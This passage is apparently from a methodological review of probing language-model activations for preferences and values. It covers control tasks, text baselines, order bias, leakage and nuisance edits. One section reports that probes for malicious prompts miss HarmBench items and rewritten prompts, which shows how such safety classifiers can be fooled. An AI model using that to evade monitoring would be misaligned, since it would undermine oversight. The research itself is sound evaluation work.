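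Fine-tuning changes the activations, so it can change the control score. Selectivity measured on the original model therefore can't be assumed to hold for the fine-tuned one.

Suppose a model likes 80% of the tasks in half of the topics and 20% in the other half. A researcher trains probes to predict whether the model likes a task, and builds a control by shuffling the labels within each topic. If a control probe correctly recognises which half a topic belongs to with probability q, its accuracy is 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q). In the original model q is 0.75, which gives 65%. Fine-tuning then makes topics easier to recognise, so q rises to 0.95 and control accuracy to 77%.

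| | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on real labels | 75% | 85% |
| Accuracy on shuffled labels | 65% | 77% |
| Selectivity | 10 points | 8 points |

The control rose by 12 points, although its labels contain no information about preferences within a topic. A clearer representation of topics is therefore enough to explain the rise from 75% to 85%, which does not by itself show that training strengthened the model's encoding of its preferences.

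Accuracy on the control task was 35 points below the maximum in the original model and only 23 points below it in the fine-tuned one. That left less room for selectivity after fine-tuning, so a small fall was to be expected and doesn't show that the encoding became weaker.

A change in the labels can also raise the control score. Suppose fine-tuning gives the model a strong dislike of maths, and topic now explains 80% of the variance in its utilities instead of 50%. The best correlation a topic-reading probe can reach with the shuffled utilities then rises from 0.71 to 0.89, even if the activations stay the same. To help distinguish this from a change in the activations, the researcher can assign each topic a random utility and use the same values for both models. Any real change in the score on this second control then comes from the activations. With only a dozen or so topics, though, a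 probe may recognise them almost perfectly in both models, and the score would then not change.

A control probe should be fitted and applied in the same way as the value probe. If the value probe is frozen, the control should also be fitted on the original model and applied unchanged to the fine-tuned one. A refitted control would adapt to changes in the activations that the frozen probe cannot.

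### When the words are enough

Random labels show what a probe can do without the target property, but testing whether the probe needed the model at all requires a text-only baseline. Most of the published comparisons concern harmful requests or correct answers, where labels are easier to obtain than for preferences.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined probes that detect malicious prompts. As is usual, they trained the probes on a mixture of one collection of malicious prompts and one of ordinary prompts. The probes classified more than 98% of held-out prompts correctly. A simple classifier using only counts of words and short word sequences reached between 84% and 100%, and mostly more than 95%.

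A near-tie like this shows that accuracy on the dataset hardly distinguishes a probe that detects harm from one that reads words. It does not establish that these probes were reading words, because a probe that really detected harm would also have scored above 98%. The evidence against the probes comes from other data. One probe on Gemma-3-27B was 99.4% accurate on its own mixture, but detected none of the malicious prompts in the HarmBench collection and 1.2% of those in another, AdvBench. When Wang and colleagues used a language model to rewrite malicious prompts as harmless ones with the same sentence structure, the probes they tested classified only 8% to 37% of the results as harmless.

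Tsatsos began with prompts that are hard to classify by counting words. XSTest contains 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming vocabulary, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" Each test used a type of prompt and its safe or unsafe counterpart, neither of which the classifiers had seen in training. Tsatsos tested four text-only classifiers, based respectively on single words, single words and adjacent pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and prompt length. The one based on character sequences did best, with an AUROC of 0.728. Probes on four base models scored 0.878 to 0.931, or 0.15 to 0.20 higher.

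Much of that lead disappeared on other prompts, although one of the four models kept nearly all of it. Tsatsos trained the same classifiers on all of XSTest and tested them on 1,319 benign prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic prompts from OR-Bench. The text-only classifier scored 0.640 and the probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840, a lead of 0.03 to 0.20. For Llama-3.1-8B, which had the smallest lead, the probe's confidence interval overlapped with the text-only classifier's.

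The probes' errors suggest that this happened because they were partly detecting how dangerous a prompt sounds. At their default threshold, they flagged 29% to 42% of the benign but alarming prompts, compared with at most 3% of ordinary instructions. A probe's lead over a text-only baseline therefore depends on the test set, and a value probe that leads on one pool of tasks may not lead on another. A comparison of two models should at least use the same tasks for both.

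If the researcher records activations after the model has written some text, the baseline has to include that text too. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked small models to write conclusions from logical premises and trained probes to predict whether the conclusions were correct. They compared these probes with a classifier that used ten visible features of the answer, including its length, its format and whether it looked complete.

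With rough keyword-based labels, the ten features scored 0.870 and the probes 0.856. Keyword labels favour anything that tracks the surface of the answer, so Villuri and colleagues also obtained labels from two language-model judges. With those labels, on a 4-billion-parameter model, the ten features reached 0.947 under a strict standard and 0.970 under a lenient one, while the probes reached 0.818 and 0.837. The tested models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which are visible in the text.

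In one task from the same study, the probe clearly outperformed the text-only baselines. The prompt supplied the conclusion, and the model only had to say whether it followed from the premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning. A model with 0.6 billion parameters answered "yes" every time, but a probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, compared with 0.759 for a measure of word overlap and 0.642 for a separate text encoder.

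More than half of that 0.32 lead over the encoder did not require the model to do the task. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the prompt, a probe on the model's activations still scored 0.817, although nobody can tell whether a conclusion follows without its premises. The probe could still use plausibility, because many invalid conclusions sounded less plausible than the valid ones. Removing the premises made a larger difference where the invalid conclusion used the same words as the valid one with the roles swapped. On those, the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without.

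An outside encoder can therefore be too weak a baseline. A stricter baseline is to run the studied model on an incomplete prompt, which preserves the model's language ability and removes only the information needed for the label. For a preference probe, a researcher could give the model only the topic of each task.

Another safeguard is to build several baselines and count only the probe's lead over the best one. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, did this for factual questions, recording activations just before the model began its answer. The four baselines used the question's words, numerical features of its text, its subject area, and its expected difficulty category. On Qwen3-1.7B, a probe for whether the answer would be correct beat the best baseline by 2.4 percentage points overall but was 2.5 points worse on obscure questions. Probes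 that predicted whether the model would refuse or answer wrongly beat the best baseline by 7.4 points on Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 points on Gemma 2 2B.

Kazei warns that leads of a couple of points may be due to selection, since the probe's score is the best of 29 layers and the baseline's is the best of four. If each score had an independent random error of 2 points, the best of 29 equally good layers would appear about 4 points too high on average, and the best of four equally good baselines about 2 points too high. The probe would then lead by about 2 points even if it were no better than the baselines. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real effect is smaller. A before-and-after study can introduce the same bias if it keeps the frozen probe at one layer but searches all layers for the best refitted probe.

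### Text baselines for preferences

Gilg and colleagues' baseline for value probes was a linear probe fitted to the same utilities, using vectors from Qwen3-Embedding-8B, an off-the-shelf model that turns text into vectors. The probes on Gemma and Qwen activations both predicted utilities better than this baseline. Their lead grew when the test tasks came from a topic absent from training, where knowing each training topic's average utility does not help.

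The text-encoder baseline did better in tests further from the original tasks. It separated true statements from false ones, and political positions from each other, about as well as the value probes did. When the value probes read the end of the user's message, the baseline was better than they were at separating harmful requests from benign ones. Gilg and colleagues point out that the baseline's probe was also trained on utilities and may have picked up some evaluative structure. Descriptions of good and bad things differ in ways that any good encoder of language will represent.

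Their best evidence that the value probe captures more than the text comes from changing the character the model plays. They took 500 harmful requests, paired each with a benign request on the same topic, and added a reply that complied. With Gemma in its default role, the value probe scored the harmful versions lower than the benign ones by 4.52 on average. With a prompt that told Gemma to play an evil character, it scored them 1.15 higher. The encoder's probe, given the same conversations, scored the harmful versions lower in both cases, by 3.23 with the default role and by 1.01 with the evil character.

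This contrast occurred only on Gemma, and only when the probe read the end of the reply. On Qwen, and at the end of the user's message in both models, the value probe's difference shrank without changing sign, much as the encoder's did. The encoder can also reverse a ranking, as it did for true and false statements when the model was prompted to lie.

Even a large lead over the text does not identify the extra signal as value. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* includes a comparison that makes this plain. It fitted probes to the utilities of the finished Gemma model using three sources of features, and tested them on topics left out of training:

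| Source of the features | r on held-out topics |
|---|---|
| Gemma after post-training | 0.82 |
| Gemma before post-training | 0.63 |
| Small text encoder | 0.35 |

The middle row shows the model before the training that made it an assistant. This earlier model still beat the text encoder by 0.28, more than half of the finished model's lead of 0.47. If such a lead proved that a model had its own preferences, the earlier model would already have had many of the assistant's preferences.

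There are less dramatic explanations. A large language model captures more of a task's meaning than a small encoder does, and may represent how difficult the task is or whether a typical reader would find it offensive. Such features could predict the assistant's choices without being the model's own preferences. The report raises this possibility and compares it to a system that tracks which actions lead to food. It also suggests that the earlier model may have learned to represent what the characters in its training text value, and it leaves the question open.

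The rise from 0.63 to 0.82 is just as hard to interpret. It was largest for harmful requests, security and legal matters, sensitive creative writing, maths and coding, most of which post-training is known to target. The model may have acquired new valuations in these areas, or it may have come to represent their content more clearly. Part of the difference could also arise because the activations came from different tokens, the last token of the prompt in one model and the token that opens the model's turn in the other.

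A text-only baseline has another limitation when comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. In the test with the evil character, the prompt changed, so the encoder's output could change too. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights but not the task text, so an encoder probe fitted to the old utilities will give every task the same score before and after. If a frozen value probe's scores move, the encoder probe's unchanged scores are therefore no evidence that the movement concerns value. The value probe's scores may have moved only because some tasks became more familiar to the fine-tuned model.

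Refitting the encoder's probe to the new utilities is more useful. Suppose its correlation with the utilities rises from 0.60 to 0.80 after fine-tuning, while that of a value probe refitted on the model's activations rises from 0.87 to 0.90. The preferences now follow the content of the tasks more closely, so the value probe's higher score is not evidence that the model encodes its preferences more strongly. The value probe's lead over the encoder's probe has shrunk from 0.27 to 0.10, but this is not evidence that the model has no internal valuation. If a model likes maths and dislikes everything else, a text classifier that recognises maths will predict its choices perfectly, however the model arrives at them.

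## Case report: a preference readout whose accuracy fell from 95% to 65%

Control tasks and text-only baselines help researchers interpret a probe's accuracy only if they measured that accuracy correctly. *Relational Preference Encoding in Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) examines whether a language model's activations reveal which of two replies a person preferred. The first version, from April 2026, reported an accuracy of 95.2%, and the third, from November, reported 64.7%.

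The readout was meant to predict human preferences rather than the model's own. Its labels came from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which annotators compared two copies of a conversation that differed only in the final reply. Because these labels don't depend on the model, the study avoids the circularity of value probes. Its other steps are the same as theirs, however, so the same faults can occur in both.

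The model, Ouro-2.6B, is a looped transformer, which passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. Kirin recorded activations after each loop and trained three kinds of classifier on them. The evaluator, a neural network with about 5 million weights, took both replies' activations as input and gave a positive score if it ranked the reply shown first higher. A linear relational probe used the difference between the two replies' activations. A linear single-response probe used only one reply's activations.

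Kirin worked alone, with one model family and one dataset, so the case can't show how common these faults are or how large they would be elsewhere. But it gives good evidence of how they work. Kirin rescored the evaluator's original weights, so the fall from 95% to 65% is due to the test and not to retraining.

### The preferred reply always came first

The training data for an early evaluator always put the preferred reply first, so the evaluator learned to score every pair at about +13, which made it 100% accurate but useless. Kirin then randomised the order in training and added a flip test, which scores each pair in both orders and correlates the scores. An evaluator that responds only to content should reverse the sign of its score when the replies swap places, giving a correlation of −1. The new evaluator's correlations were between −0.92 and −0.97, so it seemed to pass.

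The flip test missed a constant bias. Any score for replies A and B splits into two parts,

s(A, B) = c + o and s(B, A) = −c + o,

where c depends on content and reverses with the order, and o is an offset that favours whichever reply comes first. If o is the same for every pair, the correlation is −1 however large o is. In the final test the preferred reply still always came first, so the offset pushed every score towards the right answer. With the preferred reply second, the same evaluator's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 19.2%.

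A simple calculation reproduces these figures. The average offset was 1.26. Suppose that c follows a normal distribution with mean 0.38 and standard deviation 1:

- With the preferred reply first, accuracy is Φ(0.38 + 1.26) = 95%.
- With it second, accuracy is Φ(0.38 − 1.26) = 19%.
- Without the offset, accuracy is Φ(0.38) = 65%.

A test that takes little compute is to score both orders and calculate c = ½[s(A, B) − s(B, A)], which removes the offset. Kirin measured 64.7% accuracy this way. Averaging the accuracies for the two orders instead would give 57%, because the offset still causes errors when the orders are balanced.

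In version 1, Kirin noticed the offset and judged it harmless as long as the order stayed consistent, but the offset raised accuracy because the order was consistent. The 95.2% should also have looked suspicious, because annotators disagree on an estimated 25–30% of such pairs and reward models trained specifically to predict these judgements reach 72–75%. Kirin suggested in version 1 that the score was higher because the evaluator measured how consistently the model's own learned values organised its activations, but withdrew that explanation in version 2. A study of a model's own preferences has no human annotators whose disagreement could show that a score is implausibly high, so the best check is how often the model makes the same choices in repeat runs.

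The offset also created a false history of the evaluator's training. An epoch is one pass through the training data:

| Epoch | Accuracy, preferred reply first | Accuracy without the offset | Average offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.0% | 63.7% | +0.53 |
| 2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | +1.26 |
| 3 | 88.6% | 65.0% | +0.83 |
| 4 | 67.0% | 65.3% | −0.04 |
| 5 | 63.0% | 65.3% | −0.12 |

The evaluator became slightly better at judging content throughout training, while its bias toward the first reply grew and then disappeared. Version 1 wrongly concluded that the evaluator peaked at epoch 2 and then overfitted, and it credited the learning-rate schedule with preserving the peak.

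### The test set contained the training pairs

For the relational probe, Kirin subtracted the rejected reply's activation from the preferred one's to get a difference Δ. Each pair supplied two examples, +Δ and −Δ, with opposite labels. Version 1 then divided the examples at random between training and test, so the mirror image of a training example often landed in the test set. The probe had no constant term, which means that

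w·(−Δ) = −(w·Δ).

Once the probe had fitted +Δ, it also classified −Δ correctly, even if it had learned nothing that applied to other pairs. The probe scored 84.5% on the last loop's activations. Version 1 had cited the exact sign reversal as a safeguard, but the leak was so effective because of this reversal. When Kirin kept each pair on one side of the split and corrected the truncation fault described below, accuracy was 61.5%.

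The same mistake pushed the single-response probe below chance, to 21.75%. Version 1 assigned each reply in a pair to training or test independently, so 74% of the test replies had their partner in the training set. Partners share the whole conversation except the last reply, so their activations are similar, but their labels are opposite. A probe that memorises a conversation as "preferred" will therefore misclassify the partner. If accuracy on the other 26% of test replies was near the corrected rate of about 54%, the probe correctly classified only one in ten of the replies whose partner was in the training set.

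Version 1 presented this result as its main diagnostic finding and concluded that the model encodes preference in comparisons between replies and hardly at all in single replies. The reported gap between the two probes was 63 points. In version 3, when both probes rank the same pairs, the relational probe leads by 0.7 points on the last loop, which is not distinguishable from zero, and by 1.3 points on all four loops combined. The score far below chance looked like a discovery, though an inflated score might have prompted a search for leaks.

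Yen (2026) independently ran into the same problem in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*. The paper's probe detected whether a passage contradicted what a model already knew, and its data contained a conflicting and a non-conflicting version of each example. Accuracy at one layer was 24.4% when the versions were split at random and 56% when both versions of each example were kept together.

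A researcher can catch this fault by counting the pairs that are split between the training set and the test set. The count must be zero. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) keeps the immediate and long-term versions of each question in the same set so that the probe can't exploit their shared text. For a value probe, a researcher could keep together all paraphrases of a task, or all comparisons that involve it.

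Even with a clean split, a probe needs enough training data. In a companion paper, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), Kirin describes a first attempt with 800 training pairs and 8,192 numbers per example. The probe scored 51% on the original Ouro and on both of its fine-tuned versions. With 32,000 training pairs, it scored clearly above chance on all three. Without the larger run, the matching 51% scores could have been mistaken for evidence that fine-tuning changed nothing.

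### Truncation removed the replies being compared

Version 2, from July 2026, corrected the order bias and the leakage, but the 56.5% accuracy it reported for the relational probe on all four loops was too low. The software kept only the first 384 tokens of each conversation, and the two members of a pair differ only at the end. Truncation removed every difference between the two texts in 615 of the 8,000 test pairs, and another 34 pairs had identical texts to begin with.

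For these 649 pairs, 8.1% of the total, the model received the same input twice, so the difference between the activations was exactly zero, and so was the probe's score. The scoring rule counted an answer as correct only if the score was positive, so it counted all these pairs as errors. The probe answered about 4,522 of the 8,000 pairs correctly (56.5%). Leaving out the identical pairs raises its accuracy to 61.5% (4,522 of 7,351), and giving each identical pair half a point, as for a guess, raises it to 60.6%.

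The audit missed the fault, though it was careful in other ways. For version 2, Kirin pinned the dataset version and random seeds, verified the model files and computed confidence intervals from 10,000 resamples. These steps help others reproduce a result, but they don't reveal that the replies are missing from the input. The audit had also just lowered several inflated results, so another low figure gave little cause for alarm.

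Counting identical inputs, or scores of exactly zero, would have exposed the problem in minutes. Version 3 fixes it by cutting long conversations at the beginning and giving ties half a point. Its probe reaches 60.6% on all four loops, while always choosing the longer reply would be right in 52.9% of pairs.

### Which faults cancel when comparing models

The companion paper also retracts a before-and-after claim. An earlier draft reported that the evaluator scored 95.2% and 95.0% on two fine-tuned versions of Ouro but only 24% on the original model, and concluded that training for reasoning had installed the preference signal. When Kirin repeated the test, the evaluator scored about 95% on all three. No record of the 24% run survives. Kirin lists a wrong model file, activations from the wrong place, a reversed order and a transcription error as possible causes. Reversing the order in the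 original model's test would have been enough to produce such a low score, since the evaluator scores below 20% on the fine-tuned models when the order is reversed.

Kirin then fitted a new relational probe on each model, using version 2's protocol and the same 8,000 test pairs. The probes scored 55.5% on the original model, 56.5% on Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, which was fine-tuned for reasoning, and 57.0% on Ouro-RLTT, a second reasoning version.

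| Comparison | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| RLTT minus original | +1.45 | +0.43 to +2.48 |
| Thinking minus original | +1.00 | −0.01 to +2.01 |
| RLTT minus Thinking | +0.45 | −0.15 to +1.06 |

Only the first difference is distinguishable from zero, and it remains so after correcting for three comparisons. This result depends on comparing the models on each pair, which removes variation in how hard the pairs are. If Kirin had treated the accuracies as coming from separate samples, the margin of error would have been about 1.54 points, just wide enough for the interval to include zero. The result means that human preference became slightly easier to read from the activations over the whole course of training, but it does not show that the model's own preferences changed.

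This comparison still contained the truncation fault, which cost each model four to five points, or about three times the difference it found. The difference survives because the fault affected all three models equally. Let t be the share of identical pairs and a the accuracy on the rest. The measured accuracy is (1 − t)·a, so the measured difference between two models is

(1 − t)·(a₂ − a₁).

With t = 0.081, a measured difference of 1.45 points corresponds to 1.58 points on the pairs that really differed. The fault barely matters here because Kirin used the same tokenizer and length limit for every model. But the comparison doesn't cover the conversations that lost their replies, so it would have missed much of the change if fine-tuning had mattered only for long conversations.

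If the fault had affected only one model, it would have produced a false change of about five points. This could easily happen when a researcher gives the original model plain text and the fine-tuned model the same text in a chat template, since the template uses up part of the length limit. Yen found another fault of this kind. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the software inserted the start-of-text token twice, once with the chat template and once during tokenization. With the duplicate token, the probe's AUROC was 0.534, close to chance, and fixing the error changed the AUROC and the choice of layer. An original model given plain text would not have had the duplicate token.

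Order bias does not cancel even if both models have the same offset. In the calculation above, suppose that fine-tuning raises the mean of c from 0.38 to 0.50. Without the offset, accuracy rises from about 65% to 69%. With the preferred reply always first, it rises only from about 95% to 96%, because there is little room left for improvement. A change in the offset itself can also outweigh any change in content, as it did between the evaluator's epochs.

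Leakage does not cancel either. If 74% of test examples have a partner in training, any difference between the models on the other 26% gets only about a quarter of the weight in the overall accuracy difference. The rest depends on how easily the probe can memorise each model's activations, which fine-tuning can change. If a researcher tests a frozen probe on tasks from its own training set, memorised details raise its score on the original model but may no longer match the fine-tuned model's activations, so its accuracy can fall even if the encoding of preferences is intact.

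In a study of a model's own preferences, order bias can also enter through the labels. Suppose the model favours whichever task comes first, and let d be the true difference in utility between tasks A and B. If the order is random, the model picks A with probability

½[Φ(d + o) + Φ(d − o)].

For d = 1 and no offset, this is 84%. If fine-tuning introduces an offset of 1, it falls to 74%, and fitting a utility model that ignores order would give a difference of 0.64. The preference would seem to have weakened by a third, although only the habit had changed. Random ordering does not prevent this. To recover the original difference, the researcher has to record which task came first and fit the offset along with the utilities.

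## Experiments that separate value from sentiment, wording and familiarity

A value probe without leakage or order bias can still respond to how a task sounds. Researchers can test for this by changing one property of a text, leaving the rest alone, and checking whether the probe's score changes.

### Editing only the nuisance

Klein ran this test on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. One dataset consists of restaurant reviews with separate labels for food and service. The probes had to predict whether a review was positive about the service, and the nuisance variable was the review's opinion of the food. Crowd workers had written variants of the reviews in which only one of the two opinions changed.

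In the main condition, the opinions of the food and the service agreed in 90% of the training reviews. Klein fitted 70 standard linear probes, which differed in layer, method and settings, and measured the AUROC of each on held-out reviews with the same 90% agreement. Klein also measured the nuisance shift, which is the average change in score when an edit reverses only the opinion of the food, divided by the gap between the average scores for good and bad service. Suppose these averages are 1 and −1. If replacing praise for the food with a complaint lowers the score from 1 to −0.4, the shift is 1.4/2 = 0.7. A shift of 1 means that the food edit moved the score as far as changing the service from good to bad would.

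Almost any rewriting moves a score a little, so Klein also made placebo edits, which replace neutral words with synonyms. The median shift from these edits was between 0.01 and 0.06. Two language models checked the real edits without being told which text was the original or which property was meant to change, and Klein kept the 86 of 210 food edits that both accepted. The real edits changed more text than the placebos, so a small part of their effect could come from the amount of text changed.

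The best probe on Qwen had an AUROC of 0.966, and nine probes were statistically equivalent to it. Their nuisance shifts ranged from 0.54 to 0.83. The table gives the corresponding range for each of Klein's four main settings, including only probes that match the best one in AUROC.

| Target | Nuisance | Shift on Qwen | Shift on Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
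| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative product review | First-person wording | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
| Negative product review | Negation words | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

Checking that a probe responds to its target would not have exposed the problem. On the restaurant reviews, every probe with a near-best AUROC also responded fully to edits of the service opinion, by 0.84 to 1.19 times the gap. In another test, on online comments, the toxic training comments usually mentioned Muslims or LGBTQ people and the other training comments usually did not. The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.94 on similar data but tended to rank harmless comments about these groups above toxic comments that mentioned neither.

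The cause was mostly the choice of training texts. In real product reviews, first-person wording is about equally common in positive and negative reviews, while negation is about twice as common in negative ones. Klein sampled the training data so that each nuisance agreed with the target 90% of the time, and the probes depended more on first-person wording than on negation. A nuisance with no natural link to preference can therefore affect a value probe if most of the disliked tasks used for fitting come from one collection with its own style.

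When Klein balanced the training data so that target and nuisance were unrelated, the average shift fell to within ±0.08 in three of the four settings. In the fourth, restaurant reviews on Qwen, it fell to between 0.02 and 0.28. Individual reviews still moved. For the median probe, the average size of the movement, ignoring direction, was 0.25, but the average shift was only 0.07 because movements in opposite directions largely cancelled out. A before-and-after study benefits from this cancellation if it averages over hundreds of tasks, but not if it follows a handful of outcomes.

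Klein also tried erasing the nuisance from the activations before fitting the probe. For the restaurant reviews, this meant finding the direction that separates good food from bad among reviews with the same opinion of the service, then removing it. This reduced the shift from 0.83 to 0.34 on Qwen and from 0.63 to 0.14 on Gemma, and changed the AUROC by less than 0.01. The method requires labels for the nuisance but not edited texts.

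The same labels allow an easier check, computing the AUROC only on texts where target and nuisance disagree. Choosing the Qwen probe that did best on such reviews, instead of the one with the highest overall AUROC, lowered the average shift from 0.69 to 0.54. With erased probes among the candidates, the average shift fell to 0.34.

Neither method can help if the target and the nuisance never differ in the available data. In Jayabahu's ally conversations, for example, the true bit and the answer the prompt prescribed were always identical, so nobody can tell from them which one a probe reads. Adding labelled rival conversations, where the two differ, produced a probe that recovered the true bit with an AUROC of 1.000 on the paper's main prompt.

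Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) show in *Probing the Probes* how much accuracy can come from correlated features alone. They trained probes for 148 kinds of object in an image classifier, then trained a second probe for each object on the first probe's false positives. The second horse probe, for example, learned to recognise images without horses that the first had mistaken for horses. The second probes detected the actual objects, which they had never seen in training, with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the first probes. The average cosine similarity between the first and second probes for the same object was 0.62.

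### Holding the task fixed and changing the preference

Nuisance edits are harder to interpret for value probes. An editor can reword a review without changing its opinion of the service, but wording a task more cheerfully may make the model prefer it. Researchers would therefore need to collect new choices for the edited tasks. If cheerful wording raises a task's probe score but leaves its utility unchanged, the probe is responding to the wording. If both rise, the probe may be correctly measuring a change in preference.

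Gilg and colleagues did the opposite, keeping the tasks the same and changing the preference. They asked the model to play a character described in a ten-sentence biography and altered one sentence, for example from "You are fascinated by TED talks on AI" to a sentence describing those talks as painfully dull. They then compared the probe's scores for 50 tasks under the two versions. The task that matched the altered interest ranked first in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and in 26 of 28 on Qwen.

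In a harder version, the prompt set two preferences against each other. For example, it might describe a character who loves cheese and finds maths tedious, with a maths problem about cheese as the task. The correlation between changes in the probe's scores and changes in the model's choices was 0.88.

A probe that only recognised the task's topic or style would have failed these tests. But the prompts contain praise and criticism of the topic, so a probe that detects whether the surrounding text is positive about a topic could still have passed. Fine-tuning removes this problem because both models can be given the same prompt, but it can also change how the model represents everything else.

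The same nuisance edits are worth running on both models because fine-tuning can change how sensitive a frozen probe is to them. For example, if fine-tuning doubles the distance between the activations for cheerful and plain wording along the probe's direction, the effect of cheerful wording on the score also doubles.

### Moral value mixed with grammar and price

One kind of value can also distort the measurement of another, which is a less obvious problem than sentiment or wording. To study this, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) wrote 17 sentences for *Value Entanglement* describing actions that ranged from very immoral to very moral. Each had four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors, which gave 68 sentences. A second set of 68 used the same actions and added an irrelevant object at one of four price levels, such as a cheap or an expensive watch on a nurse's wrist.

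In both sets, morality was almost unrelated to the other property (r = 0.05), so any larger correlation in a model's judgements must come from the model or the measurement, not from the sentences.

Several models rated immoral sentences as less grammatical. Qwen2.5-7B's ratings of morality and grammar correlated at 0.46, and Gemma-3-27B's at 0.40. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen rated the grammar of a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop at −3.77. It gave 9.29 to a sentence about spending one's retirement savings on clean water, although that sentence was missing a plural "s". Grammatical errors had almost no effect on the moral ratings. Most of the large closed models did not mix morality with grammar, but some smaller ones mixed it with price.

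To analyze the activations, Cho and colleagues defined each direction as the difference between two averages, such as the average for 48 good actions minus the average for 48 bad ones, and projected the test sentences onto it. In Qwen2.5-7B, the moral and grammatical projections correlated at up to 0.75. The moral and economic projections correlated at 0.37 in an early layer and at −0.80 in a middle one, so the sign of the correlation between two kinds of value can depend on which layer a researcher reads.

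The overlap between morality and grammar may arise because immoral acts and ungrammatical sentences are both unusual in text. Cho and colleagues tested this with perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model. Perplexity correlated with Qwen2.5-7B's grammar ratings at −0.59 but with its moral ratings at only −0.15. In a set of sentences built to have similar perplexity at every level of grammar, moral and grammar ratings still correlated at 0.40. Rare wording therefore explains little of the overlap. However, this control covers only one model's ratings, not its activations, and it matched perplexity across levels of grammar but not across levels of morality.

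Cho and colleagues also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, using only the projections because base models are bad at rating scales. They tested the difference between the two versions' correlations at selected layers:

| Model | Difference, morality with grammar | Difference, morality with price |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.05 (not significant) |
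| Gemma-2-9B | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 1.07 | 1.31 |

In Mistral, the correlation between moral and economic projections changed by more than 1 after instruction tuning, which is possible only if its sign changed. The paper's discussion describes entanglement as equal with and without post-training, which fits Qwen but not the other two models. Part of the difference could arise because the correlation varies so much between layers. If training moves a computation a few layers up or down, a comparison at one fixed layer can show a large change.

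A change in entanglement can easily pass for a change in values. Suppose a probe for economic value gives a score of

s = E + kM,

where E is the economic value the model assigns to an object, M is the moral value of the scene, and both vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between s and M is k/√(1 + k²). If instruction tuning raised this correlation from 0 to 0.58, k would rise from 0 to 0.71. Now take a watch with E = 1. In a scene of theft with M = −1, its score falls from 1 to 0.29. In a scene of generosity with M = 1, its score rises from 1 to 1.71.

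A researcher who tested only stolen goods would conclude that the model now values expensive objects less, although E has not changed. The crossed design protects against this error by pairing every price level with the same 17 actions. The moral contribution is then the same on average at every level, so the difference between expensive and cheap objects still reflects E alone.

The training may also have changed the model's judgement of stolen watches. The researcher can test this by asking both models what the watch is worth. If the fine-tuned model gives a lower price when the watch appears in a theft, morality has started to influence its economic judgement, and the probe has picked up a real change in that judgement. If the prices stay the same, the training has changed only what the probe reads.

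### When overlap is part of the value

Lu, Song and Wang (2025) argue in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* that models do not represent sentiment or truth separately from value. If so, neither can be treated as a nuisance to remove from a value probe. They asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to support or oppose 134 statements on topics such as abortion, and found the direction in which its activations varied most just before the answer. Positions along this direction had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's choices.

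Lu and colleagues then found the main direction in each of two other tasks: judging words as positive or negative, and judging statements about alphabetical order as right or wrong. Scores along the original direction correlated with scores along the new ones at 0.964 for the words and 0.995 for the statements. They conclude that goodness and truth share one axis.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two directions that separate true from false statements cleanly enough would give scores that correlate as strongly, even if the angle between the directions were large. If true statements score 1 and false ones −1 on each direction, with independent noise of variance v, the two sets of scores correlate at 1/(1 + v), which is 0.995 when v is 0.005.

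All three tasks also end with an answer that approves or rejects, and Lu and colleagues read the activation just before the model gives it. The axis may therefore represent approval in general. This would fit the finding that, in smaller models, the axis followed the model's own answers more closely than the correct ones. Steering provides further evidence of a shared axis. In all eight instruction-tuned models, adding the direction to the activations shifted judgements of sentiment and made the models argue coherently for false answers. Lu and colleagues did not test base models, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning creates or strengthens the overlap.

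Gilg and colleagues found a similar overlap without asking for a judgement. They applied their value probe to 500 true and 500 false statements that the models could classify correctly. The average scores of the two groups differed by about 1.9 standard deviations on Gemma and 1.27 on Qwen, which corresponds to AUROCs of roughly 0.91 and 0.82 if the scores are normally distributed. When they prompted Gemma to play a compulsive liar, the difference became −1.84. The probe may respond to whether the current character would endorse a statement, since a probe that simply detected truth would not have reversed.

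This matters for fine-tuning that teaches facts. Suppose a model learns that a statement it previously treated as false is true. If the statement's activation then resembles those of other true statements, the statement's score on Gemma's value probe would rise by about 1.9 standard deviations, even if the model's task preferences have not changed.

Emotional tone may also be part of how a model arrives at its preferences. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) derived directions for 171 emotions from stories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written. To limit confounds, they removed from each direction the main ways in which emotionally neutral texts differ. They also checked that activity along the directions changed with the dose in otherwise nearly identical sentences about taking a painkiller.

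The model then chose between pairs of 64 activities, and Sofroniew and colleagues converted the choices into Elo ratings. Activation along the "blissful" direction correlated with these ratings at 0.71, and activation along the "hostile" direction at −0.74. Adding the "blissful" direction to the activations for an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, while adding the "hostile" direction lowered it by 303. This suggests that the "blissful" direction influences the model's choices rather than merely accompanying activities it likes.

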